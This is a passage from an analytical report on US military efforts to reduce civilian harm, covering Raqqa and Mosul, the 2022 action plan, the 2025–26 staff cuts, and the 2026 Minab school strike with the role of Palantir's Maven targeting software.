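Like ISAF, the coalition had a cell that tracked civilian harm. According to Lewis, nobody used its data to look for trends or suggest changes in tactics. When the rate of civilian harm rose, commanders did not adjust operations to bring it down. Planners tried to limit the harm from each attack, but no headquarters managed the total harm across attacks.

The inquiries had also become narrower. Commanders in Afghanistan had often ordered full investigations, which took a lot of work but could show why a strike had gone wrong. Lewis told the CSIS audience that the military later moved to a shorter assessment report, which established only whether the harm had happened. Full investigations of every allegation would have been impractical with thousands of strikes, but pilots can't learn from a report that records only that an allegation was credible and how many people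 died.

In December 2017, two months after Raqqa fell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered a review of civilian casualties from American air and artillery strikes in the Middle East, Afghanistan and Africa since 2015. The Department of Defense says the review, which the Joint Staff finished in 2018, covered guidance, reporting and investigations, among other subjects. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon review of civilian casualties resulting from United States operations*, the review concluded that the military was following its basic procedures and that its guidance on identifying targets was sufficient and did not add to the risk of civilian casualties.

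Two members of the study group disagreed in a footnote, citing a 2013 Joint Staff report that had identified mistaken identity as a main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq. Lewis, who wrote that report, attributes more than half of the incidents to misidentification. The footnote is good evidence of forgetting, because the Joint Staff was declaring a process adequate five years after its own researchers had found it to be a leading cause of deaths. Khan's comparison suggests that if the reviewers relied on assessments like the ones she obtained, they would not have seen the problem in the records.

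The review recommended that officers seek outside information when they assessed a report, and called for boards to pass lessons back to pilots, analysts and ground commanders, according to Just Security. Army Times' *Pentagon review calls for changes to how US investigates, reports civilian war* (2019) adds that the next headquarters up would oversee these boards. Air squadrons in Afghanistan were already meeting weekly to review their strikes in 2010, so part of the proposal was to make an old practice standard.

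RAND was harsher about learning, finding that nobody compared the assessments once they were filed and that the units involved often never heard the result. Michael McNerney, who led the study, said the Defense Department had "exactly zero permanent staff" whose first priority was preparing the military to reduce civilian harm. Sewall and Lewis had recommended in 2010 that the Pentagon put one office in charge of the issue.

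Lessons didn't move from one war to the next because they had no permanent owner, and the way the military stores records made this worse. RAND found the coalition's casualty data scattered across servers, and one official had to fly to another country to fetch a database, even though the campaign was still recent. ISAF's headquarters had closed, so a new command would have had to know that the ISAF spreadsheet existed and whom to ask for it.

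Even within the campaign, staff rotation meant that officers could finish their tours before anyone told them whom their strikes had killed. US Army corps headquarters took turns running the coalition for about a year each, and one handed over to the next in September 2017, during the battle for Raqqa. Many casualty assessments took longer than that battle.

But ISAF changed its practice during the war, even though its people rotated too and it had no permanent office in Washington supporting it either. Sarah Holewinski, who spoke alongside Lewis, said civilian casualties fall whenever a commander concentrates on them, but that this does not prepare the military for its next war. Lewis, drawing on the historian Theo Farrell, added that American forces are so good at improvising under fire that they feel little need to remember what they learned.

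On that view, someone has to give each new commander a reason to learn the lesson again. McChrystal faced an Afghan president who denounced air strikes and could threaten the whole mission. The Iraqi government wanted Mosul back, and its own troops were requesting the strikes. The Syrian government was an enemy of the SDF's American backers, so it could not put similar pressure on them. The lack of pressure from a host government may therefore matter as much as the missing database, although the reviews concentrated on data, staff and procedures.

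### Whether a siege explains the toll

Townsend defended the campaign in 2017 as exceptionally precise. PAX and Airwars' *Through the Rubble* (2020) argues that precision doesn't determine how many civilians die in a city. A bomb can hit the intended building and still kill the families in its basement. But the same point supports the military's best defence, that heavy losses were unavoidable in a battle for a crowded city and don't show that anyone had forgotten the lessons of Afghanistan.

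That defence has a lot of merit. IS fighters preparing for a last stand in Raqqa dug tunnels between buildings, hung canopies over streets to block the view from the air, and forced civilians to the front line as shields. Airwars' *Death in the City* (2018) found through modelling that the intensity of an assault and the density of the population were the main drivers of harm in urban fighting. That held across campaigns with very different weapons and intentions, including those of Russia and the Syrian government. RAND named conditions on the ground and poor intelligence as the major causes of harm in Raqqa. It did not accuse the coalition of breaking the law of war, and said that American policies had gone further than the law required, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). Amnesty, however, considers several strikes to be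 violations of that law.

If RAND is right, the rules of restraint remained in place in Raqqa and the city was still destroyed. CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians* reports that between 60 and 80 percent of it was uninhabitable afterwards. Limiting the harm from each strike does little to prevent destruction on that scale when a battle requires thousands of strikes.

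But the coalition had chosen some of the conditions. It encircled Raqqa, which made escape much more dangerous for civilians, and it did too little to weaken IS positions before the assault. Amnesty International points out that commanders had long known that IS used human shields. Airwars notes that civilians had escape corridors when the Syrian government and Russia attacked Aleppo and Eastern Ghouta, but had none in Mosul or Raqqa.

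Well before 2016, American forces had learned relevant lessons from fighting in cities as well as from patrols in Afghan villages. After two destructive battles in Fallujah in 2004, Lewis writes, the US Army retook Ramadi one small area at a time, securing each and restoring services before moving on. In 2008 a US brigade walled off part of Sadr City in Baghdad, which cut insurgents off from their rocket-launching sites, and then used precise strikes inside a limited area. Both operations had large numbers of American troops on the ground and far more time, so the coalition could hardly have copied them in Raqqa with a few hundred advisers.

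Cases without a siege are the most useful for telling the two explanations apart. Razzo's house is one, and Afghanistan after 2014 is a larger one. NATO's training mission there, Resolute Support, had other problems, including Taliban attacks on cities, but American allies weren't besieging any. The mission kept a tracking cell when it took over, but the cell lost its connection with the officers who ran operations. Lewis writes that the rate of civilian harm rose and nothing changed in response, just as in Iraq and Syria. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) explains that when an American gunship attacked the Kunduz hospital in 2015, the building's location was on the no-strike list at headquarters, but neither the aircrew nor the troops on the ground had access to it.

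Knowing what caused the deaths in Mosul and Raqqa would also help show whether the siege or forgotten lessons better explains them. If officers mostly knew that civilians were in a building and judged the target worth it, the siege is the better explanation. If they mostly didn't know, or mistook a family for fighters, the military was repeating errors it had already diagnosed. After analysing more than 2,000 cases, Lewis and colleagues describe most of the civilian harm from US operations over the past twenty years as unintentional. That suggests the lessons were forgotten, but the cases come from several wars, and the military's assessments often don't record what the attackers knew.

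Airwars' *UK Inquiry into Mosul and Raqqa* (2018) found that allegations of civilian harm in Mosul closely tracked the number of munitions fired. This fits the siege explanation, since more bombs in a crowded city kill more people. But a force that was learning should have caused less harm per bomb over time, unless the move into denser districts cancelled the improvement. A better test would match strikes by type of weapon, density of the neighbourhood and whether planners had time to prepare, then compare early strikes with later ones. The military has the strike logs and outside groups have the names and locations of the dead, but nobody has published such a comparison.

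The two explanations may overlap. Lewis and colleagues argue that assessing incidents one by one becomes unworkable in high-intensity fighting, and recommend using other kinds of data to estimate harm across a whole battle. If so, the siege helped prevent the learning. Only five deaths had been conceded by the time Raqqa fell, so a commander who wanted to adjust his tactics in August would have found almost no evidence in his own records that he should.

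## The 2022 US action plan and the cuts of 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon took more than a decade to create the single office for civilian casualties that Sewall and Lewis had recommended in 2010. It acted after a drone strike in Kabul in which nobody was under fire and the crews had hours to check their target.

On 29 August 2021, as the last American troops were leaving Afghanistan, a US drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in the courtyard of a family home. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. The drone fired at a Toyota that drone crews had followed for about eight hours, believing that its driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group and had been loading water containers. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called it a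 "righteous strike". The New York Times then reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security camera footage and interviews, and a week later the military admitted its mistake. The Air Force's inspector general found no breach of the law of war and blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

Later that year, The New York Times reported on a deadly 2019 strike in Syria and published the military's casualty files. On 27 January 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered an action plan, which he released on 25 August. *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report Revealing Violations*, a Just Security article from the Center for Civilians in Conflict, credits the plan to press reports and demands from civil society. The center, an advocacy group, made some of those demands itself, but the timing of Austin's order, soon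 after the press reports, supports its account.

Congress had acted earlier, with less effect. In 2018 it required the department to name a senior civilian official responsible for policy on civilian casualties. The department named one that October and in January 2020 ordered staff to draft the policy. It didn't issue the policy, DoD Instruction 3000.17, until December 2023, more than five years after Congress had asked for it and sixteen months after the Action Plan.

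### Nine studies and one scandal

In a May evaluation of the plan, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) summarises an earlier audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Pentagon officials told the GAO that nine studies from April 2013 to March 2022 had been fundamental to the plan. The GAO found that the plan captured 61 of the studies' 68 recommendations. The studies came from RAND, the Joint Staff, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, US Army Forces Command, and the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the Air Force. The oldest is almost certainly Lewis's 2013 report for the Joint Staff.

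The plan's content therefore came largely from field experience. Analysts collected what had gone wrong on operations and turned it into recommendations, some of which were not adopted for nine years. Outsiders mostly determined when the recommendations were adopted. They also influenced the content, because some of the official studies reviewed strikes that reporters had exposed. For example, the Air Force's inspector general might not have had to explain the mistaken strike in Kabul if The New York Times had not exposed it.

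The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) opens with a version of McChrystal's argument, warning that hard-earned tactical successes "may ultimately end in strategic failure" if forces don't protect civilians. The plan extends this claim from counterinsurgency to high-intensity war, where there is much less evidence for it, and to operations without bombs or shells. The GAO found that some officials couldn't tell how the plan applied to space or cyber operations.

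### Offices instead of limits

McChrystal's directive barred patrol leaders from calling in bombs in certain situations. The Action Plan's targeting objectives contain no comparable order. They direct each command to publish a policy on how certain it must be of a target's identity, but leave the level of certainty to the command. A footnote adds that nothing in the plan is legally required, which is consistent with the advice Grynkewich and his co-authors later gave. The plan mainly created an organisation that could find out which limits were needed.

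The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, spread over four fiscal years. The first 26 actions fell in fiscal 2022, which ended five weeks after the plan came out. The under secretaries for policy and for the budget, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, chaired a steering committee to supervise the work.

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to train staff, analyse data from all commands and keep a record of lessons learned. It was to start with 30 full-time posts and grow to between 50 and 70. Congress wrote the Center into law in the defense authorisation act for fiscal 2023, so the department could not abolish it without Congress's consent. The other relevant statute, from 2018, requires a senior official for civilian harm policy and lists what the department's policy must cover, including lessons learned and a way for the public to submit allegations.

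Each regional command was to have a CHMR officer, an assessment cell to examine reports of harm, and a civilian environment team to tell planners how people lived in the places they might bomb. The plan suggested staffing the team with an intelligence analyst, a civil engineer, an urban planner and an expert on the local population. Red teams would challenge the evidence for a target before a strike. The Army was to build a database in which all commands would record civilian harm in the same format, which had not been possible with ISAF's spreadsheet or the scattered files from Raqqa.

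### From an incident to new guidance

Suppose that in a later campaign a crew watches men load containers into a van, mistakes the containers for explosives, and kills a family. The command's assessment cell gathers the reports, including any from relatives or aid groups, works out what happened, and enters its findings in the database. Analysts at the Center notice that crews in two other regions have made the same mistake, and write up the pattern. The CHMR officer at each command takes it to a working group, where the people who run targeting might decide that a red team must argue the innocent explanation before any such strike. The Joint Staff can then put the practice into its targeting manual, and the services can teach it. Later, the Center checks whether anyone still follows the practice and whether it works.

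Every step addresses a failure that the military had already diagnosed in Afghanistan, Iraq or Syria. But the Center could only advise, so a commander who disliked its findings could leave his rules unchanged, just as ISAF's commanders could have ignored the 2010 study.

The inspector general found that the Joint Staff had not set minimum standards for an assessment, such as a list of questions that every cell must answer, so two commands might record the same kind of strike in ways that nobody could compare. The Joint Staff had standardised the vocabulary for levels of certainty only in doctrine, which advises commanders but doesn't bind them. It replied that the plan had required nothing more. The inspector general also found that only a few commands had practised using their assessment cells. Testers found that the database was still unusable, although the Army had finished three of its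 five trial versions.

The best example of a lesson being put into practice is at Joint Special Operations Command, which runs some of the military's most sensitive raids and strikes. It developed its own training against cognitive bias, the kind of error the Air Force had identified in Kabul, and made the training part of mission rehearsals and preparation for deployment. The inspector general doesn't report whether the training has changed a decision to strike.

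### The inspector general's evaluation

The evaluators assessed all 133 actions between October 2024 and September 2025. They requested information and documents from commands, services and intelligence agencies, visited the Center and Joint Special Operations Command, and met nine outside organisations. Pentagon policy officials refused to let them watch a steering committee meeting or use the department's tool for tracking progress, so the evaluators depended heavily on what each office chose to send.

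By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four, according to the body of the evaluation, though its appendix lists six as mostly complete and five as partly complete. The standard for "mostly complete" was generous. An action qualified if more than half of the responsible offices had finished it or were on track, and an objective qualified if more than half of its actions were at least mostly complete. An objective with ten actions could therefore be rated mostly complete if six of them were each on track at six of ten commands, even if no command had finished any action.

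By then, though, the department had issued Instruction 3000.17 and revised eight joint manuals, and five of ten commands had drafted their own policies. The evaluators judged ten actions unlikely to be finished on time and found that four more might not meet the plan's intent. About nine in ten actions had neither problem, which suggests that the department would have completed most of the plan, somewhat late and unevenly, if its leaders hadn't changed course.

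The plan also had problems before the change of administration. Fourteen offices told the evaluators that they had struggled to hire qualified people. The steering committee didn't settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024, with less than a year to go, and even then some entries listed only "combatant commands".

In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the Center. The Army also wanted to scrap the Action Plan and the Instruction. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center. Hegseth had announced no decision on these proposals by April 2026, but offices across the department acted as though he had approved them. The steering committee stopped meeting. The Army stopped paying for its red-teaming instructors and for the database, which commands had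 expected to start using on 1 October 2025. One official told the evaluators that his or her command didn't want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change a lot.

By July 2025 the evaluators rated all 11 objectives at risk, and the department had fully met none of them when the fiscal year ended on 30 September. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with Instruction 3000.17, a policy that federal law requires it to have. *Just Security* reports this as a finding that the Pentagon is violating the law. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, made the same accusation the day the evaluation came out. The inspector general's wording is more careful, but the evidence behind it is fairly damning. The database alone was meant to serve three of the nine purposes the law gives the Center.

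Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department was complying because it had named the senior official and the Center still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance, and wrote that the Center and the policy should reflect "current leadership's priorities and direction". The inspector general answered that both laws require specific work beyond naming an official and staffing the Center, and left the recommendation unresolved.

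The Joint Staff also claimed that the department was meeting its legal duties, and disputed several criticisms of the steering committee. For instance, it said the department had completed the first objective, setting up that committee, in December 2024. But its officials and those from the commands warned that the cuts would raise the risk to American troops and missions as well as to civilians. They pointed out that striking a misidentified target also wastes a munition.

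### What the commanders told Hegseth

According to ProPublica, which reviewed internal memos, Hegseth polled the heads of the military's major commands in early 2025 on the future of the civilian harm programme. He offered them a 65 percent cut in staff, a small central office in Washington, or abolition. Nine commands chose the staff cut, and none chose abolition. The commands responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations rejected all three options and asked to keep the whole programme.

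Nine commanders in the poll picked an option that removed most of the staff, so it was not quite the unanimous vote against any cuts that it is sometimes called. But all three options cut the programme, so their choice shows only that they wanted to lose as little as possible. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, pressed to keep all 16 of its people and said it needed at least nine to function. An even cut of 65 percent would have left it with five or six.

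These officers were contradicting a new defense secretary on a subject he had written a book about, though commanders seldom want to lose staff in any case. Central Command also gave military reasons, writing that cutting the programme would increase the risk of misidentifying targets and so make American operations less efficient, and that the work had made its forces "more lethal". These objections are better evidence of what senior practitioners believe than anything they said when the Pentagon's leaders favoured the programme. General Alexus Grynkewich, who had praised it in his 2024 article, now heads European Command.

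The generals' advice didn't prevail. In early March 2025, Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that officials had told staff at the Center and at the Pentagon's policy office for civilian harm that both would close. Published staff figures for the cuts that followed differ in detail, partly because some include part-time staff or military personnel and others may not.

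| Part of the programme | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | Just under 200 (ProPublica); over 160 (Just Security) | About two dozen, some part-time (ProPublica) |
| The Center | 40 (The Intercept) | 9 (The Intercept); 7 (Just Security) |
| Central Command | 16 (ProPublica); about 10 (Just Security) | 1 (all three) |

The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) draws on the Center's unreleased annual report, which also describes an AI assistant meant to speed up the remaining work. The article gives an example of how the military now fails at the first step in learning from an incident, which is receiving evidence of it. After the US attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send Southern Command evidence of civilian casualties and learned that the command had no way to receive it. The Pentagon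 directed Airwars to the Center, which by then had nine people to cover the whole world.

The Center produced a classified study of lessons from the American air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025, but a defense official told *The Intercept* that it had been "boxed out" when it tried to examine the strikes. Wes Bryant, who ran the Center's assessments of civilian harm until the department forced him out, called the Center's contribution to the study "nominal". Bryant openly opposes the cuts, but an official still in the department agreed with his wider criticism that the Center has become a shell.

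Nobody can calculate how many more civilian deaths the cuts allowed, because nobody had established how many the programme prevented when it was fully staffed. The department had made any comparison harder in 2024, when it rejected the GAO's recommendation to set performance goals for the plan. The Pentagon has confirmed 153 civilian deaths in the Yemen campaign, and Airwars collected reports of at least 224. But that campaign began within weeks of the first announcements of cuts, when much of the staff had not yet left, and a new administration had also changed how aggressively American forces fought. It is also unclear whether the cuts contributed to a school strike in Iran in February 2026, when far fewer staff were in place.

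### The argument that it was redundant

The Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant in a February 2025 memo, according to *ProPublica*, which doesn't give his reasons in detail. *Pentagon moves to gut operations focused on reducing civilian harm* (Horton, Kelly and Lamothe, 2025) linked the cuts to the administration's wish to let commanders concentrate on "lethality". Hegseth has said that US forces don't target civilians, and has long complained that lawyers and officials restrict soldiers too much.

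There is a respectable case that the CHMR posts were redundant. Commanders had collateral damage estimates, no-strike lists and military lawyers long before 2022, and Central Command had its own policies on civilian casualties from 2016 and 2018. In 2021 the Pentagon's inspector general found that Central Command and its subordinate headquarters were following the rules for planning and carrying out strikes. The Action Plan called for a CHMR officer at more than 40 organisations, including Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, though most commands had not conducted a strike recently. An official who wanted fewer headquarters staff could reasonably start with those posts.

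The same 2021 inquiry also found Central Command's documentation of civilian casualties so incomplete that the command could not develop proper lessons from it. The case for the cuts fails here, because the older system could decide whether a strike was permissible but had no reliable way of finding out that earlier strikes had gone wrong, or why. Officers using that system killed a family in Kabul. The department left Central Command with one person and stopped the database. If redundancy had been the real concern, it could have cut posts at commands that rarely use force and kept the database and the teams in the Middle East.

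### The proposed revival

In April 2026 Colby sent Hegseth another memo, this time proposing 70 full-time posts. Under the proposal, all the regional commands could rebuild their teams, and the Center would move from the Army, which didn't want it, to the Joint Staff. *ProPublica* reports that the commanders polled by Hegseth endorsed it, and that one defense official thought the programme would be "dead" without them.

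Pressure from outside the military was growing too. Democratic lawmakers had written to Hegseth about the cuts, and Congress had appropriated $11.6 million for the work in fiscal 2026 after the Pentagon tried to cut its funding. According to the Center for Civilians in Conflict, the department estimated in 2024 that the full plan would need $72.8 million a year, and the fiscal 2027 budget request appears to contain nothing for it. The commanders' argument a year earlier had not saved the staff, but by April 2026 American strikes had killed many civilians in Yemen and Iran, and Congress was asking about them.

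Colby's proposal is also smaller than the word "revival" suggests. Seventy posts are 35 percent of the original staff, the share that would have remained under the first option in the 2025 poll. That was the least severe cut the department originally considered, and it would be returning to it after more than a year with almost nobody in the posts. Rebuilding would take longer than dismissing people did, because the commands had struggled to hire specialists the first time. In his memo, Colby justified the posts by the need to investigate harm, report to Congress and pay those harmed. This work is useful, but it happens after a strike, and the memo as *ProPublica* describes it doesn't mention the abandoned database.

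On 31 August 2026, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) reported that Hegseth had still not approved the proposal. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that in September the United States sent no delegation to a NATO headquarters meeting of a multinational civilian protection group it had helped to found. No decision on the 70 posts appears to have become public by early October. Colby has told the inspector general that his office will finish reviewing the department's policy on civilian harm by the end of the year.

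## The Minab school strike and AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. US Central Command, which carried out the attack, had one person left on its civilian harm team. It had prepared its targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. The fullest account of what went wrong is a Bloomberg investigation, which ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources are officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry and spoke anonymously.

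### What Maven does and what people decide

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have software search drone video for people and objects. Google left the project in 2018 after staff protests, and Palantir took over the work, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026). By 2026 the system drew on more than 150 data sources. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes how it merges satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ranks the targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each. These descriptions are hard to check because, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* points out, few people outside the government and its contractors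 know how Maven works.

Defense One (2026) reports that US policy still requires people to select every target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that AI lets his planners do hours or days of work in seconds, while people decide what to strike and when. But a planner who approves the top entry on a list ranked by software has also selected a target, so the policy leaves open how much the software influences the choice.

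Maven's role also depends on the kind of target. During the 2019 raid at Barisha in Syria, it flagged a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Fixed targets usually come from lists that analysts have compiled over decades. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military compound in Minab was probably on such a list, and that the military's AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Military Times puts Maven's object-recognition accuracy at roughly 60 percent. This poor accuracy probably had little to do with the Minab strike, because the mistake was already in the target's file.

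### A school with a military label

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in Iran's military. Amnesty International, cited by Military Times, concluded from satellite images that the wall between the school and the base was built between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own entrances by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website. The main US intelligence database for targeting still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

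At least one American analyst noticed the changes and, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, logged remarks about them in 2019 in a system not connected to the targeting database. As with the Kunduz hospital in 2015, someone in the military had the right information, but it didn't reach the people who needed it, even though the military had about seven years to pass it on before the Minab strike.

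The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Images of that age would date from about 2019, when the wall and the playground were already there. Either the images were older or less clear than the report suggests, or the people who looked at them didn't recognise a school. If a limit like the 180-day one in the 2009 US instruction still applied in 2026, the images were far too old for a collateral damage estimate.

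### A thousand targets in a day

In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. The New Indian Express explains that negotiations with Iran had just collapsed, so staff had only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. The IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff put the Minab site into Maven with its old label, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but officials said much of that work took several minutes with Maven. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

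The site still had to pass human review, which normally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Investigators found that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express. Adding reviewers does little good if they all rely on the same record. If five reviewers each have an even chance of spotting a wrong label and examine the site independently, all five will miss the error only about 3 percent of the time. If they all read the same database entry instead, the error could get through about half the time, as it would with one reviewer.

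Some Central Command staff also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, officials told Bloomberg, though it isn't clear why. A Palantir spokesperson denied that the company was responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. If that happened here, staff may have skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it.

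None of the reporting shows that software chose the school by itself. According to officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for the campaign. But the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that this attack did not necessarily involve the part of Maven that uses Claude. Maven may have moved the site up the target list, but the military had classified it as a base years earlier, and people approved the strike.

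Former military officials told Albergotti that humans were to blame and that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. They are right that the error began with humans. Their claim about AI is untested but has some basis. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers who notice an anomaly can request a pixel-by-pixel software comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone requested one before the Minab strike, and a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to.

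Defense One draws the opposite lesson, that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. Laurie Blank, a Pentagon lawyer in the Biden administration, told Bloomberg that haste can lead to errors. She distinguished troops under attack, who have no time to plan, from a government rushing to hit pre-planned targets in an operation it has chosen to launch. Haste can explain why nobody caught the wrong label in February 2026, but not why it was still there, given that the military had been in no hurry for most of the time since 2019.

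Nobody from a civilian harm team reviewed the site, the officials said, partly because of the staff cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine. They include mapping where civilians live and finding ways to strike that endanger them less. Cooper publicly confirmed that his team had shrunk from ten people to one, and told senators that the other nine were still working on reducing civilian casualties, according to AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths cut from 10 employees*.

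If the team had had to review 1,000 targets in three twelve-hour days, the cut from ten people to one would have reduced the time for each target from about 22 minutes to about two. In 22 minutes, a reviewer could probably have looked at a recent satellite image and searched for the site online. Officials say it is unclear whether a review would have raised enough doubt to stop the strike. Even a full team could not have prevented the strike if it was not consulted.

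### An inquiry that stayed secret

Within a week of the strike, American analysts had finished the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which indicated that the US was responsible. Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the available intelligence, had not begun by early July. Central Command had also let only a handful of officers see what a separate inquiry learned from service members, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it. A US official told Cohen that the inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that Central Command had received the findings in April but needed to look further because the failures went back years.

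That may be a good reason to delay a final judgment of fault, but it is a weaker one for keeping preliminary lessons from people who were choosing targets that week. The military could have separated fact-finding from assigning blame, as Sewall and Lewis had recommended in Afghanistan.

In mid-October, The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Bloomberg's sources were also unnamed. The Pentagon said the inquiry was continuing. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would force the release of the findings. In late November, Banner and Backbone cited legal scholars who wrote in Just Security that the United States had still not acknowledged the strike.

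Outsiders can check only part of the story. The satellite images and the school's website are public, and Cooper confirmed the staff cut on the record. The accounts of the 2019 note, the misplaced trust in Maven and the decision to leave out the civilian harm team come from officials whom Bloomberg does not name. These officials took part in the inquiry, so they are well placed to know its findings, but they may also have an interest in how responsibility is divided between analysts, commanders and software.

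The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran said in September that the US had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target, and that this went beyond negligence. It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment. The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, also sees a clear violation of the duty to take precautions. If they are right, no restraint rule like the ones in Afghanistan was needed at Minab, because existing law already required the attacker to find out what the building was.

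### The function Palantir added

After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The feature rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that should disqualify it and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said it had already caught some anomalies.

Palantir wrote the change, but Bloomberg didn't report who asked for it. Central Command may have requested it after receiving the inquiry's findings, or Palantir may have acted on its own to protect a publicly criticized product. Bloomberg also didn't report who tested the function, or whether anyone outside the company had to approve it before staff used it on real targets. By comparison, ISAF's generals signed their directives and published parts of them, so outsiders at least knew whom to question.

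Whether the function caught some anomalies is a weak test of it, because that leaves out the errors it missed and the correctly labelled targets it flagged. Suppose five of 1,000 targets have the wrong label, and the function catches 80 percent of wrong labels but also flags 10 percent of correct ones. Staff would have to check about 104 flags to find four real errors, and would still strike one mislabelled site. If they had only days to prepare, they might start dismissing flags after the first few dozen turned out to be false alarms. Making the function less sensitive would save them time but let more errors through. Someone had to choose that setting, and the choice could matter as much to civilians near a target as the wording of a tactical directive.

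It is also unclear whether the function would have saved the school. If it compares the database with recent satellite images, it might have detected the playground. But if it only uses data already in Maven, it could have missed the analyst's 2019 remarks, unless someone had also connected the system that held them. A flag also would not by itself prohibit a strike. As Bloomberg describes it, the function helps staff verify a target, which the law already requires, and adds no new limit on force.

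Palantir's denial of responsibility also becomes harder to apply, because the company said that identifying deficiencies in intelligence wasn't its job and then built a tool for finding them. Staff who, before the strike, wrongly expected Maven to catch stale intelligence now have a better reason to expect it. Building the tool doesn't amount to admitting fault, since a company can improve a product that worked as promised. By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) was describing the company's focus on civilian protection.

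### Software for the work of civilian harm staff

The Pentagon has also turned to AI for some of the work its civilian harm staff used to do. The Intercept reported that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. An assistant could plausibly help with the sorting that overwhelmed ISAF's tracking cell, such as matching a villager's complaint with a strike log. But officials told The Intercept that the department prevents the Center from investigating major cases such as Minab, and an assistant would not help much with those. An assistant that relies on the military's own records would also miss what those records leave out. In Raqqa they left out almost all of the dead until outsiders visited the sites.

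Central Command says it takes the problem seriously. Cooper has testified that the command is working to improve its efforts to reduce civilian harm, and in October it held a symposium on the subject with technical experts and foreign allies.

Advocates of AI-assisted targeting claim that it makes strikes more accurate and less harmful. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi 2026), a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, found no evidence for this in Somalia, where the military began using Maven in December 2017. *Banner and Backbone* repeats Airwars's count of 64 strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before that date and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79, or from about 0.39 per strike to 0.52.

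That is about 19 more deaths than the earlier rate would have produced, and a few bad strikes could account for them. Besides adopting Maven, the US designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, loosened its targeting rules, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and used more private contractors. The figures don't show that Maven caused any additional deaths, but anyone who claims it protected civilians in Somalia needs other evidence.

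### Lavender and the permitted number of deaths

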